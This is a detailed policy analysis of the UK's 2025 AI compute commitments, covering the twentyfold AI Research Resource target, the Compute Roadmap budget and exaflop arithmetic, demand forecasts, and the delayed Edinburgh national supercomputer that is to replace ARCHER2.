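# The AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK's 2025 compute commitments and the future of the Dawn supercomputer

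## The January 2025 Action Plan and its twentyfold target

On 13 January 2025 the UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, and agreed to nearly all of them the same day. The second recommendation was to expand the government's public AI computing service at least twentyfold by 2030. Ministers adopted this figure as a target, and many of their later promises on AI supercomputers stem from it.

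### Compute and the public machines

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Operators link thousands of them together in data centres. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the most advanced models of 2024 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as those of 2019.

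Few university groups or small firms can buy machines on that scale. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, the first phase of the UK's public service cost £250 million. It has roughly 6,500 chips, so the total cost works out at about £39,000 per chip. Most users get their compute elsewhere. In a survey that Salmon reports, almost half of respondents relied on local or private clusters, and companies made heavy use of commercial cloud services. National facilities met around 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced compute, and just under a third of academics' demand.

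The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes an "acute under-provision" of public compute, which the AI Research Resource (AIRR) is meant to remedy. AIRR gives successful applicants from research and smaller firms free time on AI supercomputers. This time is measured in GPU hours, with one GPU hour equal to one GPU used for one hour. A first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. The largest listed route offered up to 150,000 GPU hours over six months, enough for about 34 GPUs.

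Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is the smaller of AIRR's two machines. It has 1,024 Intel GPUs, and the university works on it with Intel and Dell.

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and is the UK's most powerful public computer. AIRR opened as a full service only in July 2025, according to an answer the minister Kanishka Narayan gave MPs, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was therefore not yet fully in use when Clifford's plan proposed expanding it twentyfold.

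### Clifford's commission

Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary in the new Labour government, commissioned the plan in July 2024, according to his statement in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Clifford had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in new companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. He submitted his report in September, according to Today in the Markets' *UK pledges huge increase in computing capacity to build AI industry*. When it published the plan, the government also made him the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities, to help carry out his recommendations.

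Clifford grouped the recommendations under three aims: to lay the foundations for AI, to spread its use through public services and the economy, and to secure "homegrown" AI companies. Thirty recommendations, including six on infrastructure, come under foundations and nineteen under adoption. Only one comes under homegrown AI, and it proposes a new unit to back British firms at the frontier.

Clifford distinguished three sources of compute. Sovereign compute is owned or allocated by the public sector, domestic compute is based in the UK but privately owned, and international compute comes through agreements with other countries. He expected the sovereign part to be "almost certainly" the smallest. It was meant to let the state direct capacity quickly to national priorities, give academics and start-ups the means to train models, and keep critical services running if the market failed them.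 For domestic compute, he proposed AI Growth Zones, areas with faster planning decisions and better access to power for data centres. The government named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. Clifford did not examine the needs of supercomputing outside AI, including the exascale machine for Edinburgh that ministers had cancelled in 2024, but he urged them to settle the question soon.

### The recommendations and the replies

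Recommendation 1 called for a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, backed by a ten-year investment commitment. Clifford wanted the plan to cover software, skills and wider high-performance computing as well as AI chips, and he asked ministers to consider which body should deliver such machines. The UK government agreed in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) and promised a compute strategy in spring 2025. However, it committed only to a ten-year "roadmap" rather than ten years of investment, and left the wider policy to develop alongside the Spending Review, the Treasury process that sets departments' budgets for several years. The government published the strategy in July, later than promised, as the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025).

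The twentyfold expansion is recommendation 2. Clifford wanted it to start within six months and to turn AIRR into a set of "mission-oriented clusters", each bringing together computers, data and specialists for a national priority. He also advised buying from a range of hardware makers to avoid locking the government in to one supplier. Ministers agreed and said the first step would be a new supercomputing facility that at least doubled AIRR's capacity. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would start the business case immediately and settle the site and suppliers in 2025.

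Lord Markham, a Conservative peer and former health minister, doubted that timetable. He warned in a Lords debate that a Treasury business case takes at least a year and a half to two years, by which time the officials' plans for a machine would be out of date (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 16th January 2025*, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that work was already under way, since Dawn and Isambard-AI would open to users that spring.

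In recommendation 3, Clifford proposed that "AIRR programme directors" with considerable autonomy should award large blocks of compute to projects of national importance. His models were ARIA and DARPA, the American defence research agency, where individual managers choose and fund projects without a long committee process. He wrote that spreading compute thinly "will have little impact". AIRR's entry-level award of four or five GPUs for three months illustrates his concern, although small awards also let newcomers test their code before they ask for more. Programme directors would have to turn away many sound small projects in favour of a few large ones. The government agreed to the recommendation and promised "mission-focused plans for allocation" in spring 2025, but did not say how many directors it would appoint or what powers they would have.

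Recommendation 6 was to agree compute partnerships with like-minded countries. Clifford reasoned that these would give British researchers access to types of machine that the UK lacks and make it easier for them to work with colleagues abroad. He singled out the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the European body that funds shared supercomputers, as an existing partnership to build on. Ministers agreed and again deferred the details to the spring strategy.

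Recommendation 23 concerned the AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Clifford advised ministers to keep funding and expanding its research, and to make clear quickly how they would regulate the most advanced models. He said any such regulation should protect the trust and collaboration the institute had built up. The government agreed, said it would confirm the institute's funding through spending reviews, and promised to consult on legislation about the risks of the most powerful models. It also said it intended to make AISI a statutory body. Three days later, Vallance told the Lords that strengthening the institute would include binding requirements on the developers of those models.

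### Why twenty

Clifford gave two reasons for the size of the expansion. The first was that AIRR should be able to train several AI models a year and offer researchers up-to-date equipment. The second was that AI work would need ever more computing power, so the country had to "run to stand still". In a footnote he assumed that compute requirements would keep growing fourfold every year.

The twentyfold target is far below what Clifford's assumption of fourfold annual growth implies. Over five years, that growth would multiply the requirement by 4⁵, or 1,024. A twentyfold expansion over the same period is about 1.8 times a year, and would cover only a little more than two years of the assumed growth. An AIRR that hit the target exactly would fall behind rather than "run to stand still", ending the period with about a fiftieth of its original capacity relative to need. Clifford's figure for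 the most advanced models, 10,000 times in five years, implies even faster growth, at more than sixfold a year. The target does say "at least", and a public research service does not need to match the largest companies, but Clifford did not show how he got from fourfold annual growth to a twentyfold target.

He argued that spending need not rise nearly as fast as capacity if the government "procures smartly". On the trends he assumed, a pound spent on GPUs in 2030 would buy eight times as much calculation as when he wrote, and the chips would need a quarter of the power. Twenty times the capacity would then cost about two and a half times as much as the original chips, if the government bought all of it at 2030 prices. Electricity use would rise about fivefold, if the power saving applies to each calculation.

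These are best cases. A government that starts within six months has to buy some chips early, at a worse price, and the estimate covers GPUs but not the buildings that house them. The government later pledged more than £1 billion for the expansion, as Salmon notes, or about four times the cost of the first phase. That is well above two and a half times but far below twenty. At least one critic, McQuillan (2025) in *Labour's AI Action Plan*, mistook the twentyfold increase in compute for a twentyfold increase in investment. His larger objection, that the country should be "decomputing" rather than building more of these machines, does not depend on that reading.

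### Disputes over the target

How demanding the target is depends on the starting point. In July 2024, when Kyle commissioned the plan, Isambard-AI was under construction and Dawn had about 400 chips open to early users. Measured from then, completing the two machines would already increase the number of chips sixteenfold, bringing ministers close to the target without any new orders. Ministers instead chose a later, more demanding starting point. Vallance told the Lords that Dawn and Isambard-AI would first raise the country's AI compute about thirtyfold, and that the twentyfold increase came "beyond that". His colleague Feryal Clark confirmed this in April 2025 when she spoke of expanding AIRR "a further 20 times", in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Together, the two increases would give about 600 times the public capacity that existed before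 AIRR. Chip counts are a poor measure of this growth because newer chips do more work, and the Compute Roadmap later restated the goal as 420 AI exaflops, a unit of calculating speed.

Press reports in January 2025 put the target at the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs, roughly twenty times Isambard-AI. The published recommendation does not include that number, and ministers did not commit to it. Tom Sheridan of the investment firm RTP Global thought even that was small. He compared it to the compute Meta had already used to train its Llama model, and told The Stack in *Keir Starmer wants to "unleash" AI on UK Plc* that "We are extremely far behind." He also expected start-ups to be shut out of the new capacity and to keep renting from American cloud companies. He was too pessimistic about access, since the government had promised that same day to admit small and medium-sized firms, and AIRR now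 offers them up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months. But that is equivalent to running about nine GPUs continuously, and it is only for work on products that have not yet reached the market. A start-up that wants to serve paying customers will still need a commercial supplier.

techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, had a different complaint. In techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), it argued that the planned growth of AIRR did not seem to rest on a deeper understanding of what the country needed, particularly for science outside AI. This is a fair point, given how loosely the number twenty follows from Clifford's own assumption. The government did commission a study of future demand for AI compute, but published it only in November 2026, nearly two years after adopting the target. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank,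 questioned the purpose as well. MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025) summarises its case that Britain should not compete with the United States, China and the Gulf states in training frontier models, and should lead in putting AI to use. That cuts less deeply than it seems to, because most of what academics train is far smaller than a frontier model.

The argument in Parliament was mostly about money. Alan Mak, speaking for the Conservatives in the Commons, said that Labour had cut £1.3 billion from the exascale project and AIRR the previous summer and was now setting targets with no new funding (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 13th January 2025*, 2025). Kyle replied that the earlier money "never existed", because the Conservatives had announced the exascale machine without allocating funds for it. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called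 the plan "a wish list rather than a plan" and asked where the public money would come from. Vallance answered that the programme was fully funded, and then that it would have to go into a spending review, which was the only part of his answer that addressed the years to 2030.

The remaining dispute is over whether the state should own the machines. techUK, whose members include cloud companies, pointed out that cloud providers already had the infrastructure and expertise to expand capacity quickly, and suggested that the government give researchers credits to spend with them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, cites a similar scheme, the compute vouchers in India's national AI programme. Credits are quick to issue and spare the state from owning hardware that ages fast. Clifford and others answered that a country with its own capacity depends less on foreign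 companies. *UK Sovereign AI*, a University of Bristol guest article from June 2026, argued that whoever rents AI from another country leaves someone else holding "the off switch". A decision taken abroad had just cut British firms off from an advanced model. That example supports state ownership less than it seems to, because the firms lost access to a model, and a supercomputer in Bristol would not have restored it.

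The government has moved towards a mixture of publicly owned and rented compute. It sought cloud providers to help reach the twentyfold target, in a deal worth up to £250 million according to Briefly's *UK lines up 250M cloud procurement for AI research*. The first phase of AIRR had cost the same amount. Rented chips could count towards the target under Clifford's definition of sovereign compute as capacity "owned and/or allocated by the public sector".

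## The 2025 Spending Review and Compute Roadmap: money, capacity and demand

Clifford's target had no budget until the Treasury supplied one in the Spending Review of June 2025. On 17 July the government published the Compute Roadmap, its plan for spending up to £2 billion on public compute by 2030.

### How the £2 billion divides

In the Roadmap, the UK government assigned over £1 billion to expanding AIRR and up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, to replace the ageing ARCHER2. The document's timeline splits the money into two phases. The first starts in 2025 and totals about £1 billion, which covers the Edinburgh machine and about £250 million for AIRR. The second starts in 2027 and totals up to £1 billion, of which about £750 million is for AIRR and the remaining £250 million or so appears to be for software, training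 and user support.

Little of this was new money in July. The Treasury had already committed the £750 million for Edinburgh in the Spending Review. The AIRR spending, which rises to more than £300 million in 2029, falls mostly within the same settlement. The Roadmap added dates and divided the money between projects. How much of the settlement was new depends on whether the disputed £1.3 billion that Labour cut in 2024 ever existed. AIRR and Edinburgh together receive about £1.75 billion. About £450 million of that was additional by the Conservatives' reckoning, and all of it by Kyle's.

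Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in his foreword to the UK government's January 2026 progress report, *One Year On*, that ministers had committed £2 billion to expand compute capacity twentyfold. But the twentyfold target covers only AIRR, and only about half of the £2 billion is for AIRR.

The Spending Review also gave £240 million to the AI Security Institute and up to £500 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, a new body that backs British AI companies. Both are also entitled to use AIRR's machines.

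### What 420 AI exaflops means

The Roadmap put figures on the "twentyfold" increase, with AIRR's capacity due to rise from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The same chip can do far more calculations a second when each one is less precise. Physics simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, while much AI work can use 16, 8 or even 4 bits.

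The government did not state the precision behind its figures, but Isambard-AI's hardware strongly suggests 8-bit. Dividing the machine's 21 exaflops by its 5,448 chips gives about 3,900 trillion calculations a second per chip, close to Nvidia's maximum rating at that precision. The rating assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros. Without that shortcut the speed halves, and real programs run slower still. The 21 and 420 exaflops are therefore both theoretical maximums.

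The same calculation shows that 21 AI exaflops is roughly Isambard-AI's capacity alone. The University of Bristol gives 23 for Isambard-AI and Dawn together, and Dawn's 1,024 chips would add about 1.7 at Intel's 8-bit rating. Officials seem to have left Dawn out of the starting figure, which makes the target easier to meet. Starting from 23 would raise the twentyfold target from 420 to 460, a difference of nearly two Isambard-AIs.

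Reaching 420 AI exaflops would take about 109,000 chips like those in Bristol, close to the 100,000 in press reports of January 2025. Nvidia rates the next generation, Blackwell, at more than twice the speed in 8-bit work, so around 45,000 of those would be enough. Blackwell chips can also calculate in 4 bits, at about double the speed again. Since ministers did not fix the precision, a later government could count 4-bit calculations and announce 420 AI exaflops with half as many chips, though this would not help researchers whose models need 8 or 16 bits.

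The budget looks tight but feasible. AIRR's first phase cost about £11 million per AI exaflop. To buy the remaining 400 or so exaflops with £1 billion, the government would need that price to fall to about £2.5 million. Clifford expected prices to fall eightfold by 2030, and the government is holding back most of the AIRR money until 2027 or later, when chips should be cheaper. But the same budget also has to cover rented capacity, which AIRR loses when the contract ends.

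The target's growth rate of 1.8 times a year is also slower than the market's. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by nearly 100 in five years. If sales keep growing at this pace, growth in total installed capacity will tend towards the same rate. AIRR could then meet its target and still end the period with about a fifth of its present share of the world's AI compute. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI has already fallen from eleventh in November 2025 to fifteenth a year later in the main international ranking of supercomputers, which uses high-precision calculations.

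### Who gets the compute

The Roadmap also changed the rules for allocating time on the machines. Officials wrote that the old system had favoured keeping computers busy over achieving results, and set new principles, including "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone eligible could still apply, but the government would concentrate capacity on projects with credible plans and AI at their core. It also reserved the right to redirect the machines in an emergency, such as a threat to public health.

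One track offers short awards for general use by academics, companies and public bodies, with a light application process. Another offers longer awards for scientific missions through themed calls. The government's examples were engineering biology, nuclear fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit have their own tracks and decide how to use their computing time.

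The government accepted Clifford's recommendation to appoint "AIRR programme directors", but six months later it left them out of the Roadmap. It kept his aim of backing a few large projects, but would select most of them through calls for proposals, the kind of process he had wanted to avoid. The Sovereign AI Unit is closest to his idea because its staff can give compute directly to the companies they support, but its remit is narrower. Academics who need a lot of compute for work outside the chosen missions have no equivalent body to grant it directly.

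The AI Security Institute is the only AI safety organisation guaranteed compute time. It is to use that time to evaluate advanced models, attack them deliberately to find weaknesses, and analyse the risks they pose. The government did not specify a percentage or number of GPU hours, so the allocation could be large or very small. It set aside nothing for safety researchers elsewhere and did not include AI safety among its examples of scientific missions. A university group studying how to control AI systems would have to compete in the general track or work with the institute.

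Awards through the open routes have remained small compared with "big bets". The largest listed is about 0.25% of the 57 million GPU hours that AIRR's chips could supply in a year if they ran continuously.

### Delivery since July 2025

The UK government was due to choose a site and suppliers in 2025 for the facility that would double AIRR. But the immediate steps in July's Roadmap were to look for private partners to build and perhaps run new supercomputers, begin buying cloud computing, and create AIRRPORT, a single website through which researchers could use all of AIRR's systems. The search for partners may still produce the promised facility, but ministers named neither a site nor a supplier for it when they reported on the plan's first year in January 2026.

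*One Year On* reports that the UK government also launched Isambard-AI in July 2025, earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, and decided to expand the Cambridge supercomputer sixfold by spring 2026. The government presented Isambard-AI's launch as progress towards the twentyfold expansion. This is double counting, because Isambard-AI supplies nearly all of the Roadmap's baseline for that expansion.

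The £36 million Cambridge project adds capacity, but it is too small to be the facility promised for 2025. If "sixfold" refers to AI exaflops, Cambridge would go from about 1.7 to 10, and AIRR as a whole would grow by two-fifths, from 23 to about 32, rather than double.

How much capacity the cloud money adds depends on how quickly the government spends it. At an assumed price of £2 per hour for a chip like those in Isambard-AI, £250 million would rent about 14,000 chips for one year, more than tripling AIRR's capacity for that year. Spread over four years, the same money would rent about 3,600 chips, which would add about two-thirds of an Isambard-AI and last almost until the target date. Rented chips will count towards the target only if the government is still renting them in 2030.

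In April 2026, an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), still described a programme running on two clusters, in Bristol and Cambridge. Counting the full Cambridge expansion but no cloud capacity, AIRR would have about a thirteenth of its target. To reach that target of 420 by the end of 2030, it would have to grow about 1.9-fold every year from the end of 2026. That is only slightly faster than the original pace, and most of the money was always due from 2027. The weak point is lead time, because large machines take years to plan and install, and a supercomputer meant to run in 2030 needs a site and power supply well before then.

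The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in 2026 that DSIT and the research funder UKRI had been too slow to replace the country's supercomputers, according to a parliamentary call for evidence (UK Parliament, 2026). The government had warned in the Roadmap that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Some of the new money will therefore replace old capacity.

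Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, lowered expectations at the time of the January 2026 report, saying of data centres, "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" (The Stack, *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*). In June, Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy for British start-ups, and the government put £1.1 billion into the chip industry (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). The chip money was for companies that design and make hardware, not for equipping AIRR's machine rooms.

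A month later, Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT, the department in charge of this work. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports the closure and an urgent question in which peers pressed the government on funding and strategy for AI and science. Responsibility for AI moved to the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Kanishka Narayan became minister for AI across both and now attends Cabinet, according to a letter in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The same letter records that Clifford, no longer the prime minister's adviser, had taken a lobbying role at the American AI developer Anthropic. The reorganisation does not seem to have changed the target or the budget. BIST published the studies that DSIT had commissioned, and in November a Lords committee still treated the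 Roadmap as government policy.

### What the spending returns

One of these studies, which BIST published in November 2026, estimates the economic return on the UK's investments in AI compute broadly, rather than on AIRR alone. Salmon reports that its central estimate is £6 for every £1 of public spending.

At that rate, the Roadmap's £2 billion would return £12 billion, but the estimate is not strong enough to support that projection. AIRR has been fully open for little more than a year, and new drugs or products take years to earn anything, so most of the return must be a forecast of what research will lead to. The average return is also a poor guide to the return on further spending. The first machines went to researchers who had been short of compute, and presumably supported many of their best ideas. Twenty times as much capacity might support equally good projects or weaker ones. The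 estimate is reasonable evidence that AIRR was worth building, but much less certain evidence that it is worth making twenty times larger.

### How much compute the country needs

The size of the expansion should depend on demand, which techUK thought the government had not studied closely enough. Officials had done some modelling, and the government's compute evidence annex includes a McKinsey model of supply, demand and the gap between them. In the Roadmap, the government promised a user forum and a public library of real research tasks for testing new machines.

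The consultancy Technopolis carried out the government-commissioned demand study with another consultancy, London Economics, and relied heavily on a survey. Their form, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, asked people how many GPUs they used, how they expected that number to grow, and what obstacles they faced. The researchers also searched five years of academic publications to see which disciplines were turning to AI.

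According to Salmon, the headline result is that UK demand, measured in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, will rise from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. These totals are hard to believe. A year has 8,760 hours, so today's figure would require about four million H100s running continuously. At roughly 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw around 3 gigawatts, while the Roadmap's forecasts imply that all UK data centres had about 2 gigawatts of capacity in mid-2025. The 2031 figure would require about 125 million H100s and, without more efficient chips, far more electricity than Britain uses at its peak.

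British users can rent chips abroad, which might explain part of the gap. It does not explain how national facilities could meet 15 per cent of demand, which would take about 5 billion hours a year, about 100 times what AIRR can supply. The 15 per cent may be a share of users rather than of hours. Reading "million" for "billion" would not resolve the discrepancy, because total national demand would then be about 4,000 chips, fewer than Isambard-AI has.

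The growth rate is more useful than the totals because an error in the unit would cancel out. Technopolis projects that demand will rise by a factor of about 30, or between 1.7 and 2 times a year depending on the starting year. AIRR's target of a twentyfold expansion works out at 1.8 times a year. If Technopolis is right about growth, the expansion would roughly preserve AIRR's present share of national demand, which is a better argument for the target than Clifford gave.

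Even the growth rate may be too high. The survey invitation, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Your chance to shape funding into national AI and HPC infrastructure*, was addressed to people who already used high-performance computers for AI, and stated that their answers would directly shape government investment. Respondents therefore had an incentive to predict large needs, and Technopolis warns that users of national facilities are probably over-represented. The UK government's earlier forecast, made when it launched the Roadmap, was far lower. It expected demand for advanced compute to grow 5.7-fold by 2035, or about 1.2 times a year. The two forecasts may define demand differently, but they would justify very different public services. If demand grew 1.2 times a year, a twentyfold expansion of AIRR by 2030 would greatly increase its share of the country's compute.

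In the search of publications, references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent in five years, and Technopolis concluded that future demand would be spread across many fields. That fits poorly with a policy of allocating compute in large awards to a few scientific missions. But references to AI are a poor measure of demand for GPUs, since humanities researchers can write about AI without using a supercomputer.

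London Economics found in its separate evaluation of AIRR that the machines had met demand in their first period, but that allocations through the Sovereign AI Unit were starting to strain them.

On 23 November 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into the country's computing infrastructure, which Business Quarter describes in *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). The committee will ask whether Britain has too few machines or whether people cannot get access to those that exist. If access is the main problem, the cloud credits that techUK suggested might help sooner than another supercomputer. The committee will also examine whether the public programmes are large enough, what "sovereign" capability should mean, and how firm the promises of private investment are. Those promises matter because the government expects private companies to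 build most of the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres that it thinks the country will need by 2030. The committee scheduled its first hearing for 24 November and is accepting written evidence until 15 January 2027.

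## The Edinburgh supercomputer: cancelled, revived and delayed

The Compute Roadmap set aside £750 million for Edinburgh, reviving a project that the same Labour government had cancelled in August 2024. ARCHER2, the general-science machine that the new supercomputer will replace, closed on 20 November 2026, and EPCC does not expect to open the successor until 2028.

### The exascale plan of 2023

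An exascale computer reaches at least one exaflop at the high precision that scientific simulations need. ARCHER2 reached 19.5 petaflops, about a fiftieth of that, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). When ARCHER2 opened in 2021, UKRI already believed that researchers would need an exascale machine to answer some scientific questions.

By then officials had been working on the idea for two years. *National Supercomputing* (Parsons, 2025), a set of slides by EPCC's director Mark Parsons, dates the first draft of a business case to August 2019. Ministers did not approve it. In March 2023 an independent review for the government recommended starting at once, so that the country would have an exascale machine by 2026. That month Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, announced about £900 million for exascale and AIRR together.

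On 9 October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site for the supercomputer. Installation was to begin in 2025, according to EPCC's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023). Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, said the machine would support research into AI safety, life-saving drugs and clean energy.

Labour took office in July 2024 and shelved the project within weeks. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* puts the shelved funding at £800 million for the exascale project and £500 million for a planned expansion of AIRR. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reports that a separate £300 million for AIRR was unaffected because the government had already distributed it.

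### Whether the money existed

Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, told a Lords committee in November 2024 that he thought the money had never existed. He complained that nobody could show him a single departmental document confirming the funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). He said he had three choices: take the money from the rest of his budget, carry on as though it existed, or ask the Treasury for money it did not have.

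The Conservatives disputed this. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, told the BBC that officials had advised ministers before the election to expect an underspend that year.

Both statements can be true. An underspend might have covered a first instalment, but not an £800 million project lasting several years. Hunt had announced the money without settling DSIT's budgets for those years, and according to Parsons's timeline, officials were still revising the business case when the project stalled. John Womersley, an adviser to the university, told Times Higher Education that people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead. Kyle seems to have been right about the budget, but cancelling was still a decision about priorities. The National Audit Office attributes it to "short-term affordability challenges", and the Treasury found nearly the same sum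 ten months after the cancellation.

By then the university had spent £31 million on a new wing for the machine. That money was not wasted, and some of it did not depend on the 2023 promise. The wing appears to be Computer Room 4, which EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026) dates to December 2020. A regional investment deal supported the room, which was originally meant to house a data service. The university had also paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. New connections can take several years, and the National Audit Office concluded that the replacement machine could be switched on in 2027 only because this connection was already in place.

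### What came back in 2025

On 29 May 2025 Parsons warned an audience in London of a "high risk" that the country would have no national supercomputer after November 2026. On 11 June the Treasury announced up to £750 million for a new one. On 17 July, the day it published the Roadmap, the government named EPCC the first National Supercomputing Centre, according to EPCC's *Press releases*.

The UK government wants a network of centres with this title to prepare datasets, write software and train researchers, as well as run computers. It has also given EPCC a say in choosing the machine it will operate. This is the first time the centre has taken part in buying a national machine, and Parsons chairs the procurement group.

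The budget is £50 million below the cancelled project's, but the 2023 announcement gave no breakdown, so the two figures may not cover the same things. The £750 million has to cover construction, the computer, five years of power and staff, and a reserve for overruns. In a notice to suppliers, UKRI (2025) estimated the computer at £300–330 million including VAT, less than half the total. Electricity will take a large share of the rest. A machine drawing 24 megawatts all year uses about 210 million kilowatt-hours, which at an assumed 20p each would cost £42 million a year, or £210 million over five years.

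Both versions of the supercomputer were for large-scale modelling across the sciences, with AI as one use among several. The University of Edinburgh's *University set to host £750m national supercomputer* lists medicine, climate change and national security among the uses, but not the AI safety research that Donelan had mentioned.

The promised performance did change, and official descriptions of it are hard to reconcile. In the Roadmap, the UK government projected a capacity that would rank among the five fastest supercomputers "of today". Fifth place in June 2025 required only about 0.56 exaflops. Data-Driven Innovation's *'Step-change' for UK's digital horsepower*, from an Edinburgh innovation programme, promises 50 times the power of ARCHER2, or 0.975 exaflops. The National Audit Office expects exascale performance only "in the best-case scenario". Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive,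 was more cautious still. He told MPs in June that the machine would be in the world's top 50, but that he could not give a ranking before seeing what suppliers offered (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). ARCHER2 was more than four years old when it ranked 88th in March.

Parsons had argued for at least two exaflops. The design cancelled in 2024 had 24,000 GPUs, and he expected that 8,000 to 12,000 of the chips available by early 2027 would reach one exaflop. Fewer chips would mean less memory and smaller simulations, so a machine with the same headline speed could do less science. His target looks out of reach with the hardware budget. AIRR's first phase cost £39,000 per chip, and at that price £300–330 million would buy about 8,000 chips, the bottom of his range for a single exaflop. Newer chips may well cost more.

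### A science machine and an AI machine

A simulation of air flowing through a jet engine divides the space into many small cells. The computer calculates how each cell changes over a tiny step of time, taking account of its neighbours, then repeats this for the next step. Small rounding errors can build up over thousands of steps, so the simulation needs 64-bit numbers. AI training can use less precise numbers because it consists of many approximate corrections.

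Chips can be good at AI calculations and mediocre at 64-bit ones. Isambard-AI is rated at 21 exaflops for AI but reaches only about 0.2 exaflops in the 64-bit test used for the international rankings. A one-exaflop machine in Edinburgh would be about five times as fast in that test. As an example of work that needs such a machine, Parsons cites a project with Rolls-Royce to simulate a whole gas turbine in operation, which involves calculating a trillion separate quantities. The aim is to certify engines partly by simulation. The researchers planned to run the simulation on an exascale computer but had to use ARCHER2.

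Parsons does not seem to share techUK's worry that a policy built around AI could neglect such research. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Event summary*, he regards AI as one application of supercomputing and thinks it makes no sense to set the two against each other. The Edinburgh machine will rely on GPUs and run both AI work and simulations. It may differ more clearly from AIRR in who gets time on it, since AIRR favours projects with AI at their core and the national service is for science in general.

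Edinburgh's capacity does not count towards the twentyfold target, which covers only AIRR. Lord Vallance listed the Edinburgh money separately from the AIRR expansion in July 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025). The exclusion matters because the machine could have a high AI rating, and a government falling short in 2030 might be tempted to include it. If it had 8,000 to 12,000 GPUs as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 8-bit work, it would add roughly 75 to 110 AI exaflops, around a fifth to a quarter of the target.

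### Building the room and buying the computer

Work on the building is further along than work on the computer. Computer Room 4's power capacity is increasing from 6 megawatts to 30, of which 24 will be for the supercomputer. EPCC compares the room's capacity to the consumption of about 14 Edinburgh Airports, in a space the size of a sports hall. Cooling and electrical equipment take up around 70 per cent of the building. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that the contractor finished the steel frame in September 2026 and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the last beam. Parsons says the work is on schedule.

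The purchase is late. In October 2025 UKRI expected to invite bids on 4 February 2026 and have a contract from 1 September, provided that DSIT and the Treasury approved the business case. The competition did not open until the end of July, and EPCC expects to announce the winner in early 2027. As of December 2026, the project has a building frame but no supplier.

The opening date has moved much less. The Roadmap said the system would come online in 2027. By March 2026 the plan was to switch it on that December and admit researchers early in 2028, and EPCC now expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. Because the purchase slipped by about half a year and the opening hardly moved, the supplier will have less time, about a year, to build, deliver, install and test one of the largest computers in Europe.

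ARCHER2 is a discouraging precedent. It opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected. The National Audit Office calculated that it would have been the world's 13th fastest computer had it opened on time, rather than the 22nd. Supercomputers often need replacing after about five years, so a delay of that length uses up much of a machine's best period. Edinburgh has one advantage this time, which is that the new system will resemble large GPU machines already running elsewhere in Europe, and scientists have spent the years of waiting adapting their programs to such machines.

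### The closure of ARCHER2

ARCHER2 (2026) told its users that access would end at 17:00 on Friday 20 November. After that, they could not log in or retrieve files from its main storage. If the new service opens in the first quarter of 2028, the UK will have been without a national supercomputer for 13 to 16 months. Researchers at more than 1,100 institutions had contributed to publications that relied on ARCHER2, according to the University of Edinburgh.

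Parsons wrote in the autumn newsletter that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its successor would arrive. Giving UKRI's account to the Public Accounts Committee in June, Chapman had said that it saw the need for a replacement in good time and wrote a business case, but there "just was not enough fiscal headroom" to proceed. He said UKRI had since paid for several smaller machines, which from November would together provide more capacity than ARCHER2 did. "There should be no gap for the users," he said.

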